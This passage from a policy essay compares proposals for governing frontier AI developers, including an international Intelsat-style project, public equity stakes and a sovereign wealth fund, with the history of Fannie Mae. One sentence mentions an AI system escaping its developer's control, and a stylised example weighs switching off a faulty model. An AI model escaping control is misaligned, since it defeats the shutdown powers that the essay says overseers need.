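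The plan divides power between countries to prevent that monopoly from becoming an American dictatorship. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Half the computers would be outside the United States, and every founding government could switch the data centres off.

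The voting rule needs careful drafting. Other founders would hold 15 per cent of the equity, countries that accept the project's rules would share 10 per cent, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. Companies could buy from that last part but not vote. If they bought all of it and their shares simply dropped out of the count, the United States would have:

52 ÷ (52 + 15 + 10) = 67.5 per cent of the votes

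That is just over two-thirds. The only remaining check would be the founders' agreement, which requires six of the nine countries, including the United States. A treaty could avoid the problem by fixing the American vote at 52 per cent, whoever owned the other shares.

Supervision is the plan's weakest point. Members would need the project's permission to train any model that used more than a set amount of computing, so the only large developer would also license its potential competitors. The project would also judge which outside countries were in good standing and cut the others off from trade in AI. Fannie Mae never had such powers, and the conflict of interest is closer to that of Bill Pulte, who chairs the companies he regulates.

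Belfield avoids this by proposing a separate International AI Agency, modelled on the body that inspects nuclear plants, which could oversee the allied partnership. It would still answer to governments with a stake in the project, but its staff would not be trying to finish the next model.

The Intelsat plan is much stronger on relations with private firms. The project would own the models and could choose a different contractor by a two-thirds vote. USEC could threaten to resign because the government had no replacement ready, a problem the treaty addresses at least legally. In practice, the contractor would still be hard to replace because it would employ the researchers who understand the models, so the project would be wise to keep two contractors working or have a capable staff of its own.

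Private shareholders without votes would also have less power than Fannie Mae's shareholders did. The contractors would still have many reasons to lobby, including to get larger budgets and the right to sell the models commercially. They would have to persuade several governments on major decisions, but only the US government on everything else.

The treaty's time limit is welcome, since a company with a permanent charter can keep its privileges by blocking new laws. But the plan leaves open what happens if members miss the deadline. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI had arrived, and any country that liked the interim terms would want the committee to delay. The long conservatorship of Fannie Mae suggests that missing the deadline should trigger an outcome nobody likes, such as an end to the ban on rival projects.

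MacAskill worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions, the concentration of power and how unusual the arrangement would be, but he tentatively prefers it to well-regulated private development. On the tests used here, it is better than Bostrom's single company at limiting private influence and showing the public what it is paying, but worse at separating the developer from its supervisor. Giving the licensing to another body would remove much of that disadvantage.

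### The government as a shareholder

Supporters of public stakes base their case on the fact that AI companies trained their models on other people's work. Senator Bernie Sanders says that "AI was not created out of thin air" in his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. *The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a summary of his bill, quotes Altman making a similar point about humanity's collective knowledge. If the public helped create the value, it seems reasonable for the public to own some of it.

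Sanders expects his fund to be worth about $7 trillion. A yearly dividend of 5 per cent would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for every American. Newsday reports that the President would nominate, and the Senate confirm, a seven-member commission to manage the fund and use its votes to block harmful decisions. An owner with half the votes can act faster than a regulator and object to a decision that breaks no rule.

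Critics quoted by The Center Square think the tax would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive AI development abroad. This objection is serious for a 50 per cent tax on shares but much weaker for a 5 per cent donation. The commission's independence is also doubtful, because after Trump v. Slaughter, Congress may not be able to stop a President from dismissing its members. A President who could dismiss them would have great influence over every large AI company.

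Zuckerman raises the opposite worry, that a public fund might protect AI companies from regulation and competition. If a safety rule reduced the companies' value by a tenth, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and the yearly payment would fall by about $100 a person. Voters might accept that for the sake of safety, but the companies could now tell millions of people that the rule would reduce their payments. The same rule would take only $5 billion from a 5 per cent stake in a company worth $1 trillion, which is unlikely to sway the Treasury by itself.

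Small stakes can cause trouble in another way. In 2025 the government took 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, along with warrants to buy more. According to Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, documents from a shareholder lawsuit indicate that the board felt it had little choice. A government lawyer reportedly told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The finance chief was also advised, according to the documents, that the board should consider the "benefits of having a friend in this administration", including help with finding customers.

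These are Intel's own papers, and the full notes of the meeting remain sealed, so officials may remember the meeting differently. The papers still show that the advice to accept the deal cited the prospect of official favours. The government had leverage because it controlled grants that Congress had already approved for Intel. An AI developer that needs export licences or permission to release a model would be at least as exposed to such pressure.

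By December 2026 the Trump administration had stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Lincicome (2026), in *The True Scandal of the Nvidia Saga*, argues that conflicts are inevitable once the government becomes a player instead of a referee. But he also describes conflicts at Nvidia that didn't require a federal stake, so keeping the government from owning shares would solve only part of the problem. Trump personally bought Nvidia shares a week before his administration loosened export rules on one of the company's chips, though Lincicome says it remains to be seen whether the two were connected.

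Norway owns a great deal of business with little of this trouble. Its fund, built from oil revenue, holds more than $2 trillion, spread across thousands of companies worldwide. An American fund could do the same by taking shares from AI companies, selling them gradually and buying a broad mix of investments. The public would keep a share of the gains, and the government would have less reason to favour the companies it regulates. But Sanders would lose the shareholder votes he wants and would have to rely on regulation to slow AI down.

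Economists have also warned that the United States would be borrowing to invest, because it runs a deficit. That is a good objection to buying shares in Nvidia, but a weaker one to accepting shares that companies donate or pay as tax.

### How well the comparison with Fannie Mae holds

The comparison is strongest where a government depends on a company that it also regulates and partly owns. It wants the company to be safe, profitable and available for its own use, and these aims will sometimes conflict. Such conflicts can arise without mortgages or debt, as they did at USEC, a uranium company. Belfield adds that technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500 share index, and doubts that any American government would want to damage them. Fannie Mae's creditors reasoned similarly when they assumed that the government would not let it fail.

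It is weaker where investors finance the company with shares. If a company is worth $1,000 billion and owes $100 billion, its value can fall 90 per cent before creditors lose anything, so a guarantee would add little and shareholders have strong reason to watch the company closely. Fannie Mae owed more than 95 per cent of its assets. But a share price can fall very quickly, and Friar's remark shows that at least one AI company had thought about borrowing more against less equity. A charter could cap debt as a share of the company's assets while its debt is still too low for the cap to constrain it.

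Fannie Mae had decades to build its position because mortgages hardly changed. An AI company's lead might disappear within a year, and its political influence with it, unless its charter bans rivals. But fast change also makes supervision harder. OFHEO took almost ten years to write its stress test and never updated the model behind it. A safety test for AI would be out of date in far less time.

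The largest difference is in the kind of harm, since Fannie Mae's failure caused financial losses that the Treasury could cover. A capital requirement would not stop an AI system from helping someone build a weapon or from escaping its developer's control, and no rescue fund could reverse the damage. A charter for an AI company therefore needs tests before release and the power to switch a model off, as well as the financial rules that Fannie Mae lacked.

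Even so, the old commitment problem returns in a new form. Imagine that AGI Corp is the only supplier and its model shows signs of a dangerous fault. Switching it off would cost the economy $200 billion. Officials think there is a one-in-ten chance that leaving it on will do $1,000 billion of damage, which is $100 billion on average, so they leave it on. If other companies could take over most of the work, switching it off might cost only $40 billion, and they would do it. (All these numbers are invented.)

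Choosing between one AI developer and several is hard because competition makes it easier to switch off a bad model but harder to pause before building one. People will prefer a single developer if they fear a race more than dependence on one supplier, and several if they don't. Belfield offers a partial solution in which one project trains the most advanced models and many licensed firms adapt and sell them. The government could then close a bad seller without much disruption. Withdrawing a model that all the sellers used would be harder, so the project would need to keep an older, well-tested model ready to replace it.
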